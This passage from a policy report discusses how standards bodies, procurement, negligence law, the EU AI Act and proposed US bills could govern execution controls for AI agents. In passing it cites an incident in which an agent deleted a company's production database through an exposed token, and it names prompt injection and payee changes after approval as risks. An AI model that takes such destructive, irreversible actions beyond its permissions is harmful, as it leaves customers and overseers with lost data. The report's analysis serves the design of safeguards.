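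| OpenID Foundation | High on identity | Medium | High | Medium | Strong for sign-in and access |
| Agentic AI Foundation | High on agent tools | Fast | Medium | Low | Strong among developers |
| OWASP | High on attacks | Fast | Very high | Fairly high | Indirect |
| Cloud Security Alliance | High on cloud controls | Fairly fast | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |
| Microsoft | High | Fast | Low | None | Strong among its customers |
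| AIUC | High on testing | Fast | Low | Low | Growing |

### Dividing the work

Because the bodies have different strengths, splitting the job among them makes more sense than giving it all to one. The IETF or the OpenID Foundation could own the technical formats, NIST could own the control catalogue, and independent assessors could do the testing. The Agentic AI Foundation could try out the formats in real products before they became final.

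The three parts would have to fit together closely. To prevent a change of payee after approval, for example, they might look like this:

| Part | Owner | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Format | IETF or OpenID Foundation | The fields of an approval that works once, for one exact payment |
| Control | NIST | Every payment above a set amount needs such an approval |
| Test | Accredited laboratory | Change the payee after approval and see whether the money moves |

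A similar arrangement already covers encryption products. NIST's standard for them, FIPS 140-3, adopts the requirements in ISO/IEC 19790. Accredited laboratories test the products, NIST and its Canadian partner review the results, and US agencies may protect sensitive information only with products that pass. Many vendors take part, but some have waited more than a year for the final review. An agent's vendor might replace its model several times a year, so such a wait would be tolerable only if the payment checker were certified separately from the model.

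All three parts need the same definitions of "agent" and "action", so coordination would require more than the letters that standards bodies usually exchange. The definition of "agent" in the October incident practices is a reasonable start because it covers the software around the model and any helper agents. It would need a companion definition of "action" to avoid a repeat of the arguments over the Orange Book's term "named objects".

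Versions are a harder problem, because if the format, the catalogue and the test suite each have two versions in use, a product could be certified against any of eight combinations. Publishing all three together once a year, with the previous edition still valid, would cut this to two. The owners could still add new attacks to the tests between editions.

Somebody also has to accredit the assessors, and it shouldn't be a company that sells certificates or insurance. National accreditation bodies already do this for other kinds of testing and certification under ISO's rules. They would need assessors who understand agents, and such assessors are probably scarce.

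The main weakness of dividing the standard among three owners is that a problem can be left with no owner. Railway's deletion interface was neither an agent nor a format for connecting agents, so each body could have thought another was responsible for it. NIST's planned gap analyses could help find such cases, but NIST has no authority over the other bodies. A small steering group of representatives from the three owners, customers and hosting companies could decide who has to fill each gap.

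### Procurement and contracts

Governments can give a standard force without passing a law, by refusing to buy products that don't meet it. The US already does this for cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme in which an assessor checks a service against controls from SP 800-53. If NIST finished the agent overlay, FedRAMP or an individual agency could add it to the requirements for products that include agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work on agents because the results may influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

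Procurement affects only companies that want the government's business, so a small software company that never deals with the government could ignore the standard. However, a vendor that has built a control for one large customer will often sell it to others.

Private contracts can cover some of the rest. Money has to pass through a bank or a payment network, so banks could refuse to give agents direct access to accounts unless each payment carried an approval for that exact amount and payee. Nobody has comparable control over emails or file deletions, but a few large hosting companies store much of the data that agents could delete, and they could limit agents' access in the same way.

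Contracts can't protect people who aren't party to them. The car-rental customers whose bookings PocketOS lost had no contract with Cursor or Railway, so they would have to rely on PocketOS or go to court.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

US courts can find that a company failed to take reasonable care even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A company that followed an outdated standard for AI agents could lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

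The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a hosting company could delay deletions by 48 hours at a cost of €20,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of a mistaken deletion that costs customers €5 million, the expected loss is €50,000, so the company should add the delay.

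Courts rarely have such exact figures, and the formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. A standard still helps a court assess each part of the formula. It shows that the precaution exists and that other companies can afford it, and the incidents that led to the requirement are evidence of the risk. But a company that hadn't adopted the standard could argue that its own controls were just as good.

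A legislature can give a voluntary standard more force by rewarding companies that adopt it, without punishing those that don't. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if they maintain and follow a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. A similar law for agents would have to cover mistaken payments and deletions, which often involve no breach of personal data. It should also require companies to show that their controls worked in practice, or written policies alone might be enough to defeat a valid claim.

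### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU has a formal way of linking voluntary standards to binding law. For the AI Act, it works as follows:

1. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as human oversight and resistance to attack.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail.
3. JTC 21 writes them, and national bodies comment and vote.
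4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard can then give companies a presumption of conformity.
5. A company whose system follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can still act if they find that the system doesn't comply. If no suitable standards are available, the Commission can write "common specifications", and following those gives the same presumption.

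ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it would give this presumption only if the Commission cited it in the *Official Journal*. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but the Act has no separate category for them, and its detailed requirements depend mainly on what a system is for. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk. The accounts agent probably isn't, so a presumption is neither available nor needed for it. A company that buys a general office agent and then uses it to choose between job applicants may take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

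Even for high-risk agents, the Act only partly covers execution safety. It requires stop controls, logs that companies must normally keep for at least six months, and cybersecurity measures that should cover prompt injection. But it does not explicitly require an approval to apply to one exact payment or backups to be out of an agent's reach. JTC 21 could add some of this detail under the Act's general requirements, at least where a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights justifies it.

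The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, has also postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay gives JTC 21 time to finish, but it probably won't help ISO's proposal on agent trustworthiness, which on a 36-month track would be finished about a year after the later date.

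The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may matter more for ordinary business agents because it covers software sold in the EU whether or not it is high-risk AI. Most of the Act is due to apply from December 2027. It requires software to record relevant internal activity and protect against unauthorised access, and it also uses harmonised standards. It generally leaves out services that customers use only through a website, so two accounting agents with the same abilities could fall under different rules if one vendor supplies software to install and the other offers its agent only through a website.

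### The US proposals

The US has no comparable law. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

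| Proposal | Main difference | Effect on an agent's execution controls |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Indirect, if evaluators consider how the model behaves with tools |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Indirect, through liability |

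As Transformer describes them, all three concern whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. None directly regulates execution controls in deployment, such as those that determine whether a company's accounts agent can reach the payroll. The model that deleted PocketOS's database could have passed a review for catastrophic risks, because the damage came from an ordinary mistake and a badly protected token.

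The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the standard force. If developers had to pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties, they would have reason to insist that customers use a proper harness. But the customer usually chooses the agent's tools and permissions, so holding only the developer liable would put much of the cost on a company that can't see a stray access token. The liability rule would work better alongside a standard that specified what each company must control.

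The proposed regulator could also use execution-safety tests, since an advanced model behaves differently when it has tools. But even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months.

### Voluntary or mandatory

A voluntary standard can change quickly, which matters while nobody knows the best way for agents to delegate to each other. Companies can adopt the parts that suit them, and a small open-source project doesn't have to pay for an audit before releasing code. A bad requirement, such as human approval of every command, also does less damage if people can ignore it.

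The companies most likely to ignore a voluntary standard are often the ones that need it, and they can undercut more careful rivals. Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by asking for a certificate. The people whose bookings or salaries are in a buyer's database usually can't, because they have no say in which agent is bought. Protecting them is the best reason to make some controls compulsory.

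A mandatory standard has to name who must comply, including hosting companies such as Railway. It also needs an authority with enough staff to check that they do. Otherwise honest companies would pay to comply while careless ones ignored the standard and risked getting caught.

The case for legal compulsion is strongest for the few requirements where a breach would cause serious harm that is hard to undo, and where a tester can clearly establish whether an agent complies. An agent shouldn't be able to approve its own large payments, for example, or destroy both live data and its only backup. The law could set the required outcomes and recognise a voluntary standard as one way to meet them.

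The EU's experience shows the main risk of that approach. Delays in writing the standards were one of the Commission's chief reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, so companies that preferred a later deadline could benefit from slow work in the committee. A law on agents should therefore provide that if the standard isn't ready by a fixed date, the short list applies anyway and each company has to show by its own tests that it complies.
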